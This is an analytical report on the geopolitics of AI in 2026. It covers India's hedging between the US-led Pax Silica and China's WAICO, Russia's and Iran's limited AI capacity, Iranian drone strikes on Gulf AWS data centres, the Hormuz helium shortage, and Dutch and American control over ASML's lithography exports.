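India's foreign policy rests on strategic autonomy, which means deciding each issue for itself and avoiding any alliance that would oblige it to take a side. The idea goes back to independence in 1947, when India's leaders did not want to replace British rule with dependence on Washington or Moscow. During the Cold War they called it non-alignment. India now joins groups on both sides and tries to keep each from limiting what it does in the others.

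India's ties with Russia are the clearest example. Russia supplied 36% of India's arms imports between 2020 and 2024, half the share it supplied a decade earlier. India cannot end this reliance quickly, because fighter jets and air-defence systems stay in service for decades and need Russian parts. American officials will hesitate to share their most sensitive military systems, including those that use AI, with forces that use Russian equipment and host Russian technicians.

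China is a harder case for India because it is both a rival and a supplier. The two countries fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962, and a clash there in 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India responded by banning TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and it later kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. But India's electronics factories still depend on Chinese components.

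India's relations with China have since improved. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) reports notable progress on the border in August 2026. It traces the reset to a meeting between Modi and Xi at the 2024 summit of BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes China, Russia and Iran. It partly attributes India's renewed interest in Moscow and Beijing to strained relations with the Trump administration.

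India acted in line with its doctrine in 2026. Modi joined Xi and Putin in signing a declaration that condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran. India also chaired BRICS that year and tried to keep the group from becoming openly anti-Western, as DW's *India looks to steer BRICS away from anti-Western turn* (2026) describes. In November India signed a technology agreement with the United States.

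Australia and India also reacted differently to the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices. India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on office machines, but the technology minister said India would run DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers. India treated both Chinese and American products as security risks but still wanted to use them.

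### From exclusion to Pax Silica

The United States was slow to treat India as a trusted partner in AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced chips. It put Australia in the top tier with 17 other allies and partners, and India in the second, where buyers faced licences and limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

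India was missing again that December, when the United States launched Pax Silica. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) lists Australia among the seven signatories. India hadn't taken part in the discussions. American tariffs on most Indian goods were then 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil, and India had little to offer a group that many people thought was about chip factories.

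In January 2026 the American ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, announced that India would be invited to join Pax Silica. In early February the two countries agreed on an interim trade deal. Bhandari thinks the deal's unusually firm commitment to rules of origin will help India look trustworthy. These rules decide where a product counts as made, and can stop Chinese goods from passing through India as Indian ones. India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February, the last day of its AI summit.

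India also signed an addendum with the United States in which both governments promised to align their regulation and strengthen chip and energy supply chains, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. In Bhandari's reading, Pax Silica was always more about AI than chips, and one of its aims is to spread American technology in place of Chinese technology. That explains why Washington would want India in it, since a country can be a valuable customer without having a chip factory. Simanjuntak (2026) adds that India brought chip-design talent, mineral processing and political weight as a member of the Quad, its security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia.

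Bhandari warned in March that Washington would have to assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw the technology they adopted. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that Indian financial companies had been asking Anthropic for early access to its Mythos model since April, because they wanted to find weaknesses in their own systems before hackers did. In early June, according to The Wire, India joined a small group of countries with access to a preview of the model. On 12 June the American order blocked foreigners from the newer versions, which was almost exactly the kind of withdrawal Bhandari had warned about.

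India asked for a promise of no more abrupt cut-offs, and American officials gave one at a Pax Silica summit later that month. The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) collects the press reports. The promise has some value because breaking it would embarrass Washington, but no one has described it as legally binding. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the American commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

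### India and China's AI organisation

India declined to join WAICO, the AI organisation that China launched in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Russia, Brazil and South Africa were among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. WAICO had 38 members by August, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. A year before the launch, Indian officials were already planning to welcome international talks about AI but stay out of the Chinese body, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*.

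*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, argues that this risks isolating India, because most of its oldest BRICS partners will discuss AI rules without it. The danger seems modest, because India can speak for developing countries without helping Beijing to do so. It hosted its own global AI summit in February, and in August it led BRICS members to promise joint research on emerging technologies.

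India's foreign policy as a whole is still uncommitted, but on AI it now leans towards the United States. On 15 November India signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, the United States and seven other countries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration provides for working groups on supply chains and on protecting sensitive technology from unauthorised access. India is now in the main American AI grouping and outside the Chinese one.

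### How valuable is India as a swing state?

A swing state is a country that both rivals want on their side and that has committed to neither. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) applies a version of the term to middle powers with technical ability and room to manoeuvre, and uses India as one of three cases. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, goes further and argues that India's engineers, data and market make it indispensable to Washington.

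The market argument is good if the race is commercial. China keeps the leading American AI services out, so India has the largest population that American companies can still compete for. They have acted as if they believe this. In late 2025, OpenAI and Google both gave many Indians free access to their paid services for a year or more. If Indian companies built their products on Chinese open-weight models instead, the United States would lose its best chance of making its technology the world's default.

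A supplier that does well in India's large market will also have a tested product to sell to the next few billion users. A model that works cheaply in a dozen Indian languages, on a basic phone with a poor connection, will probably work in much of Africa and South-East Asia too.

But many Indian users bring in little money. Income per person is below $3,000 a year, and someone who accepts a free subscription may not pay for the next one. In a race to superintelligence, a hundred million users would matter less than another hundred thousand advanced processors, which India cannot make. India's engineers would matter more than its users, but India could hardly withhold them. Its technology companies earn more than half of their export income in the United States, so a ban on work for American firms would hurt India first.

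India's threat to choose China isn't very believable either. China claims territory that India governs, arms Pakistan, and cannot spare many advanced chips. Bhandari points out that American export controls have left Chinese hardware companies so busy with demand at home that they are passing up the Indian market. Washington knows this, so it has less reason to make major concessions than if India could plausibly side with China.

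India's credible option is to commit itself less. It can run Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, fund Indian ones, let its companies buy cheap Chinese equipment where available, and refuse American requests to exclude China from particular projects. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and to restrict Chinese suppliers only for its own reasons, if at all. If India committed itself less, American companies would lose sales and influence, but China would not gain many more chips.

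India can therefore ask for reliable access, investment and fewer restrictions on chips, and in 2026 it got some of each. It lacks the leverage to demand the most advanced models on its own terms or a veto over how Washington controls them. Its bargaining position would improve if Indian companies could train a model good enough to replace American ones in banks and ministries, or if China had chips to spare and its border with India stayed peaceful.

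## Why count Russia and Iran, which have little frontier AI of their own?

Russia and Iran count because they can damage what the United States and China have built, even though they have almost nothing to sell that would make either country's AI better. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Russia has more ways to attack than Iran does, including the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but it has not openly attacked American or Chinese AI infrastructure.

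### What Russia can build

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has since fallen far behind. Its fastest machine on the public list of top supercomputers is Yandex's Chervonenkis, which dates from 2021. It has 1,592 Nvidia A100 processors, equal in computing power to about 500 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has around 160 times as much.

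Russia's real total is larger, but nobody outside Russia knows by how much. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so Russian companies have good reason not to disclose what they buy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months. If each held eight H100-class processors, that company alone supplied nearly 9,000, many times the number in Chervonenkis but only about a ninth of the number in Horinger.

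Russia can't make substitutes. Its largest chipmaker, Mikron, makes chips at 90 nanometres and above, and the 90-nanometre process was new in about 2004. Russian firms designed more advanced chips and had TSMC make them until Taiwan joined the sanctions.

Two companies build most of Russia's large models. Sber, a state-controlled bank, released the open-weight model GigaChat Ultra in November 2025. It has 702 billion parameters, but its design follows DeepSeek's V3, which came out eleven months earlier. Yandex, the search company, started its YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and trained it further. These models work well in Russian and let ministries avoid American services, which is probably all most of their users need.

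Many of the people who might have built better AI in Russia have left. Russia's digital minister said in 2022 that about 100,000 technology workers, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad and not returned. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024, renamed itself Nebius and now rents out AI compute from Amsterdam. In 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion, so some of Russia's best engineers are now building data centres for an American company.

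### What Iran can build

Iran is much weaker in AI than Russia. American sanctions bar Nvidia from selling AI processors to Iran, so its universities and companies rely on older cards and whatever traders can bring in through neighbouring countries. The best-known Iranian supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a speed of about 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion calculations a second. One Nvidia server with eight H100s is roughly as fast on the same kind of arithmetic.

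Iran has good mathematicians and engineers, but many of the best leave after their first degree. During the war, the government has also cut most of the population off from the internet for long periods, which few start-ups could survive.

So far Iran has found it easier to use other countries' AI than to build its own. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian government-backed hackers used its Gemini models more than government-backed hackers from any other country did, for tasks such as researching targets and writing phishing messages. An Iranian model would have to be very good to be more useful than an American model accessed through a false account.

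### Russia's nuclear weapons

Russia has about 4,300 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, more than the United States and about seven times as many as China had in early 2025. This matters most if the race is to superintelligence. In the dominance doctrine, the leader may be able to cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the leader did this to its main rival but not to Russia, Russia could still destroy its cities, so the leader would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

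Russia protects some of its nuclear missiles by moving them around on submarines and heavy trucks. That works only while an enemy can't find them. AI that was very good at searching satellite images and sonar recordings might weaken this protection well before anyone built a superintelligence, and Russian generals might believe it had done so when it hadn't. They would then have reason to put more missiles on high alert, or to make threats while they still worked.

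The November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi about keeping humans in military decisions does not cover Russia, even though Russia has more nuclear warheads than either the United States or China. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack has killed the country's leaders, and it keeps secret how much of the system is automatic.

Russia's nuclear weapons are of little use in an AI race unless its leaders think a rival's AI would leave them defenceless. Otherwise, nobody would believe a Russian threat to start a nuclear war over a training run in Texas. The weapons also give Russia no say in who buys chips or which country's models most of the world uses.

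### Hackers and saboteurs

Spying carries less risk. In late 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into Microsoft, which spends billions on security, by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login check. They read senior executives' emails, and by March 2024 they had used what they found to reach some of the company's source code. Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud provider at the time, but there is no public evidence that the hackers took model weights.

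Russia would get more out of stolen model weights than its small stock of processors suggests. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, but running a copy for a few hundred analysts or hackers takes only a handful of servers. The copy would fall behind within months because Russia lacks the compute to keep improving it.

Russia's military intelligence service has done more physical damage. In 2015 its hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours. In 2017 its NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world and cost them roughly $10 billion. Western officials also blame the service for parcels that caught fire in German and British depots in 2024. Russia also targets the Netherlands, the home of ASML, where a court in 2025 sentenced a Russian former employee of the company to three years in prison for passing chip technology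 to Russia.

It is hard to say how much such attacks could slow AI down. A six-hour power cut would be only a nuisance, because data centres have backup generators and developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Destroying the large electrical transformers that supply a site would be much worse, since replacements can take two years or more to arrive. But an attack on that scale inside the United States would be close to an act of war, and Russia has mostly kept its sabotage in Europe below that level.

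### What Ukraine taught Russia about drones

The war in Ukraine has given Russia's army more experience with drones than almost any other, but much of what people call battlefield AI there is ordinary remote control. The table sorts the main kinds by who or what makes the decisions.

| Weapon | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack drone | Keeps itself steady | Flies it by video link and chooses the target |
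| Fibre-optic drone | Keeps itself steady | The same, through a thin cable that jammers can't block |
| Basic Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran-2 | Flies to fixed coordinates | Enters the coordinates before launch |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Follows a chosen target over the last stretch | Finds the target and locks on to it |
| V2U | Navigates by camera and, according to Ukrainian intelligence, looks for targets itself | Chooses the area; any later role is unclear |

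Jamming is the main reason for adding AI to drones. A jammer near the target cuts the radio link just when the pilot needs it. The pilot still chooses the target, but a drone that can recognise a tank in its camera picture no longer needs the link to hit it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found in 2025 that this kind of guidance had raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

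The V2U drone is the best candidate for a Russian weapon that selects its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence took apart downed examples in 2025 and found a Chinese-made computer board carrying an Nvidia Jetson, a small module sold for robots and cameras. The drone could run image-recognition software on that module, but this doesn't prove that it selected a target without human approval. Ukraine also has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming.

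These modules cost hundreds of dollars, compared with tens of thousands for a data-centre processor, and smugglers can carry them in a suitcase. A country can therefore be years behind in frontier AI and still have good AI in its weapons. This suggests that, at least for now, having the best model isn't enough to win a war. Russia also fixes faults in its drones within weeks because its soldiers report them from the front, and its factories can build the new version by the thousand.

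Russia can also defeat jamming without AI. From 2024, it widely used drones controlled through a spool of optical fibre instead of by radio.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iran designed the Shahed drone, supplied it to Russia in 2022, and then helped Russia build a factory for it. Four years later, Iran used the same family of drones against American data centres.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Before dawn on 1 March, Shahed drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes fires and failed banking apps across the region. Drones also struck AWS sites in Bahrain that month. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Haranas,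 *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility.

The UAE's air defences had shot down more than 2,200 drones and 551 ballistic missiles by 10 May. Even a defence that stops almost every attack can fail to protect a data centre, because a few drones are enough to start a fire or cut the power.

Iranian claims and confirmed damage are easy to mix up, so the table separates them.

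| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March | Drones damage AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain | AWS confirmed it and Iran claimed it |
| April | Iran threatens Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others, then the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi | Threats only |
| 21 July | Iran says cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain | Iran's claim, with no confirmation from Amazon or either government in the first days |
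| By early August | The United States attacks an Iranian data centre | Press report |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on restoring some of the data | AWS's own statement |

The July strike is the most doubtful entry. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for it the day after, and pointed out that the Bahrain service had already been offline for months. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) later treated the strike as fact and cited satellite images of extensive damage. The images support the claim, but earlier drones had damaged the same facility, so damage alone doesn't establish what the missiles did. (CNN also dates the first Bahrain attack to 30 April. That was the date of AWS's last public update before July, and AWS itself dates the strikes to March.)

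### How long were the services down?

On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE availability zones. These zones are groups of data centres with separate power, so that a fault in one leaves the others running. AWS was still working on other damaged zones and gave no date for finishing. AFP's *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) takes the announcement to mean that the sites themselves cannot restart, but AWS also promised to replace the infrastructure, so it may yet reopen in both countries.

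Most customers had moved long before, by restoring backups elsewhere or copying data they could still reach. A bank that had kept copies in another country lost days or weeks of normal service, while one that had kept everything in a single zone may have lost its data for good. Laws that require data to stay inside a small country make permanent loss more likely.

Iran's strikes barely affected Amazon's business. Haranas reports that AWS earned a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, even though its Bahrain region was offline the whole time. There is also no sign that the damaged sites were used to train frontier models. Iran showed it could destroy American computing capacity, but the capacity it destroyed mattered mainly to Gulf banks and ministries.

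Microsoft reported that Russia aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in the 2022 invasion, so CNN isn't quite right to call physical attacks on data centres new in 2026. Ukraine had just begun moving its data to clouds abroad, and its government kept working. Distance and backup copies helped in both wars. The Gulf attacks were new in that the buildings belonged to an American company and served customers in countries that had not joined the bombing.

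### Why Iran chose data centres

Iran argued that the data centres were military targets. It published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike, and said that Amazon served American military intelligence. Amazon does share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft, which the anti-interventionist Quincy Institute publishes, reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, running on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

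This is reasonable evidence that Amazon's cloud helped the American war effort, but not that the buildings in Abu Dhabi or Bahrain did. AWS has data centres on six continents, and the Pentagon has its own reserved ones. Nobody can tell from outside what a particular building is processing, and Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor, told CNN that the same data centre can hold military and commercial data without any label to show it. An attacker can therefore easily justify a strike, and the host government will struggle to disprove the justification.

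Alignment with the United States also played a part, because Gulf states that accepted its terms for chips took on some of its enemies. The United States had required the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to drop Huawei equipment before they could buy American chips. G42 was then one of only two non-American companies on Iran's target list.

### The stalled lease in Abu Dhabi

The biggest loss may be data centres that are never built. In May 2025 the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi and said that OpenAI would eventually take a fifth of it. More than a year later OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The UAE is now considering putting data centres underground.

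The lease was still unsigned when the war began, nine months after the announcement, so the drones are not the whole explanation. OpenAI may already have had doubts about cost or chip licences. The war surely made the decision harder. Insurers have raised their prices or refused to cover some sites, and an insurance executive told CNN that little can be done to harden a data centre against bombs. Even OpenAI would notice the loss of one gigawatt, though it could build the same capacity somewhere safer if it found the electricity.

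### What happened in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran also used its geography as a weapon. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, which is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Iran closed the strait with mines, drones and warnings to shipping. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero, and oil peaked at $126 a barrel.

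Gas matters more to AI than oil, which has little direct effect because few data centres run on it. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all burn imported gas to make electricity. Taiwan bought nearly a third of its gas from Qatar and had storage for only about 11 days. TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's power.

Chipmakers also depend on Qatar for helium. In an etching machine, helium flows behind the silicon wafer and carries heat away without reacting with anything. Qatar separates helium from natural gas while chilling the gas for export, so when that process stops, helium production stops too. Liquid helium is hard to stockpile in large amounts because it slowly boils away even in insulated containers. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that about 30% of the world's supply had been cut off since the war began, and that other unreactive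 gases exist but cost far more.

Taiwan was the most exposed large buyer. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Buyers had largely overlooked this growing chokepoint in the supply of a gas that costs very little compared with the chips it helps to make.

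Even so, the chip factories kept working. Worldwide foundry revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter of the war. Higher prices explain some of that, but a serious stoppage would have shown up in the figures. Chipmakers could outbid hospitals and balloon sellers for the remaining helium. By July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In October the US government added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

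Iran therefore raised the cost of making chips without delaying AI much. It also left three American allies more dependent on American helium. A longer closure during a war over Taiwan would be more serious, because the island would lose gas supplies to both the closure and the war.

### The war in December 2026

The fighting continues on a smaller scale. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The agreement lasted three weeks. After Iran hit several ships in the strait in early July, the United States resumed air strikes and began a second naval blockade of Iranian ports.

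Trade has adapted to the war better than diplomacy has. By mid-October the Middle East was exporting slightly more oil than before the war, partly through pipelines and ports that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, and traffic through the strait was at about 82% of its prewar level. Ships were still being hit, and *Conflict With Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, lists two container ships that had sunk by 14 October.

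On 3 December Iran claimed that a mine had set another oil tanker on fire. The American military said that its blockade had turned back 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Iran's nuclear programme, control of the strait and sanctions all remain in dispute. Until these disputes are settled, any new data centre in the Gulf is at risk of attack by Iran, which has already hit several.

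### Could anyone do this to data centres in America?

Iran's strikes show that a mid-sized, heavily sanctioned country can use cheap drones to put a wealthy neighbour's data centres out of use for more than half a year. They are much weaker evidence that Iran could do the same to the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Bahrain is about 200 kilometres from Iran, whose longest-range missiles are thought to reach about 2,000 kilometres, but Texas is more than 11,000 kilometres away.

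Distant sites can also be attacked. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged bombers, some of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A data centre is a bigger target than a bomber and can't be moved. But the operation took 18 months to prepare and relied on surprise. A similar attack might knock out one data centre, and the owner could then shift work to others. Iran, however, is close enough to Bahrain to attack sites there repeatedly.

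Cyberattacks can reach targets that are out of range of drones. In 2023 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into control equipment at several American water utilities, mostly because the devices still had their factory passwords. One Pennsylvania utility had to run a pumping station by hand. Disabling a guarded data centre would be much harder, though the water and power systems that serve data centres may be easier to attack.

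Of the two, only Russia could certainly destroy data centres in America, and it would need missiles that would provoke nuclear retaliation. It has few tested options on American soil between hacking email accounts and launching such a strike. The Gulf war is more relevant to plans to spread AI compute among friendly countries. An American company that builds in the Gulf gets power and money quickly, but it also puts processors where a regional enemy can hit them. Data centres in Japan and South Korea face a similar risk because they are within easy range of North Korea and China.

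### Do China, Russia and Iran act as a bloc?

China, Russia and Iran trade, share weapons and vote together, but they don't fight for one another as members of an alliance like NATO would be expected to. Russia's 2025 partnership treaty with Iran contains no promise of mutual defence. China and Russia condemned the attacks on Iran, but neither entered the war, even after Khamenei was killed.

Russia's dependence on China is the strongest tie. China accounts for about a third of Russia's foreign trade, while Russia accounts for about 4% of China's. American officials estimated that China supplied roughly 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023, much of it for weapons. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Russia has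 since joined WAICO, China's AI organisation.

In AI, Russia needs processors from China more than anything else, but China has few to spare. Any processor Huawei sent to Moscow would be unavailable to a Chinese lab. Open-weight models are easier to share because China loses nothing when Russian companies download them, which helps explain why Yandex built on Qwen.

Russia is uneasy about depending on China. In 2025 the New York Times obtained an internal document from Russia's security service that called China an enemy and warned that Chinese spies were after Russian military technology. China would gain from what Russia has learned in Ukraine about drones and jamming, but Russia has little else that China can't buy elsewhere. A Chinese victory in the AI race would make Russia still more dependent on China, so Russia is probably better off with a long race that nobody wins.

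The Hormuz crisis divided Russia, China and Iran more clearly. Russia sells oil and gas, so it earned more when prices rose. China had been getting about a third of its oil through the strait, and it bought most of Iran's oil exports, which the American blockade now stops. Disrupting the strait is Iran's best weapon, but it hurts China, Iran's most important customer. On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own chipmakers and hospitals. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect Gulf supplies to recover quickly.

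China also does several times more recorded trade with Saudi Arabia and the UAE than with Iran, and it would like to sell them data centres. Iranian attacks that frighten American cloud companies away from the Gulf might help China make those sales. But a Chinese data centre there would need the same electricity and shipping lanes as an American one, and an Iranian attack could hit it by mistake.

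In an AI race, China, Russia and Iran would most likely cooperate where it demands little of them, by sharing open models, passing along drone parts and evading sanctions. China has less reason to help Russia and Iran disrupt the race, because it is in talks with Washington about AI incidents and is slowly building a chip industry that a wider war would set back. Russia and Iran have much less to lose from disruption, and China can't count on either to ask permission before causing it.

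## Which other countries have as strong a claim?

The Netherlands has the strongest claim of any country outside the seven, because nobody can mass-produce the most advanced chips without machines that only one Dutch company makes. Britain, France and the Gulf monarchies each pass some part of the four-role test, but they all rely on the United States in ways that limit what they could do. The remaining candidates have weaker claims, and North Korea and Pakistan are on the list mainly because they have nuclear weapons.

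### The Netherlands and ASML

Lithography machines that use light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, while ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Light that short is hard to make and hard to steer. An EUV machine does it like this:

1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum at 70 metres a second.
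2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake.
3. A stronger pulse vaporises the pancake into plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light.
4. Mirrors send the light to the mask, which reflects the pattern for one layer of the chip.
5. More mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the silicon wafer.

The machine repeats the first three steps 50,000 times a second to get enough light, according to ASML. It uses mirrors because glass lenses would absorb the light, and a vacuum because air would too.

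ASML has no competitor in EUV lithography partly because the technology took so long to develop. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a company history, starts with Hiroo Kinoshita, a Japanese researcher who presented the first EUV images to a sceptical audience in 1986. American national laboratories took up the idea with money from Intel and other chipmakers, and ASML began its own programme in 1997. The programme's head once predicted volume production by 2006, but the first product made with EUV, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. Much of the delay came from the light source, which had to reach 250 watts before a machine could print 125 wafers an hour. Japan ran a rival programme, but its lithography companies, Nikon and Canon, never sold an EUV machine. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought stakes in ASML to help pay for its research, so a newcomer would have had to win over customers who had invested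 in its rival.

A newcomer would also have to replace ASML's suppliers. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) count 5,100 suppliers, and more than 100,000 components in each machine. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and the lasers, respectively, and the droplet generator comes from the United States. Germany therefore has its own chokepoint, though few lists of important AI countries mention it.

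China is trying to build its own EUV machine. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters report of a prototype in Shenzhen, built by a team that included former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for making one was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

Based on ASML's history, Low and colleagues expect commercial Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s and immersion DUV machines, the best of the older kind, in the mid-2030s. But a month after they published this forecast, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that China was already mass-producing immersion DUV machines for delivery this year. The report rests on one source, and the machines may prove too slow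 or unreliable to compete with ASML's, but it is a reason to expect China's machines somewhat earlier than ASML's history suggests. For EUV, Jo (2026) still saw a large gap in October, in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

### Who decides what ASML may sell?

The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, but the United States has had a strong influence on which ones it refuses.

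| Date | Change | Who then handled the licences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch stop approving EUV sales to China | The Hague |
| September 2023 | Dutch rules start to cover newer immersion DUV machines | The Hague |
| Late 2023 | American rules start to cover two older immersion models | Washington |
| September 2024 | The Dutch adopt their own rule for those two models | The Hague |

The 2023 changes followed an understanding that the Netherlands and Japan reached with the Biden administration that January. Washington badly wanted the deal, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, because China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment it had just lost, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

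The United States can restrict exports of a machine built in the Netherlands through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods that contain American technology or are made with it. ASML's machines used to be exempt because less than 25% of their content was American (Bits&Chips, 2023), but the United States ended the exemption in late 2023. The American licence requirement does not apply if an ally has an equivalent one. The Netherlands regained control of the licences by adopting its own requirement, and ASML (2024) announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

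A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would go much further. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also end servicing and technical support at every factory of five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and CXMT. Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching these rules. The US Commerce Department would then impose them on foreign equipment, unless it used a national security waiver to allow more time.

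The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to", but also that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill this month (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML could afford to lose sales in China more easily now, because China should provide about a fifth of its revenue this year, down from nearly a third last year. The company also made a record €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter.

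The servicing ban would probably hurt China soonest, because CXMT's attempt to make high-bandwidth memory for Huawei depends on DUV machines that need regular maintenance. Limiting sales may well make Chinese companies build their own tools faster, as ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues, but China would still have less memory and fewer processors in the meantime.

The Netherlands would count as a supplier because its choices affect what China can build. American officials have been lobbying The Hague about ASML since 2018, which suggests they think those choices matter. But the Netherlands doesn't fully control what it supplies, since ASML cannot build an EUV machine without American parts and Dutch governments have given way each time Washington pressed hard. Withholding machines would also work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have.

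### The United Kingdom

Britain is home to a frontier lab, but an American company owns it. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Google bought the company in 2014 for more than $500 million, and many people in Britain took the sale as a compliment to British AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) now calls the failure to keep it a major strategic loss. In 2016, Japan's SoftBank bought another British company, Cambridge-based Arm, whose designs are the basis of the central processors in Nvidia's newest AI systems.

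A British government could disrupt DeepMind's work, but Google has thousands of AI researchers in California and most of its data centres are outside Britain. Google would lose some months and some staff who refused to move, but Britain could not keep the models.

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the leading American labs have voluntarily let it examine some models before release. The institute gives Britain unusually good knowledge of what frontier models can do, but it can't stop a company from training or releasing one.

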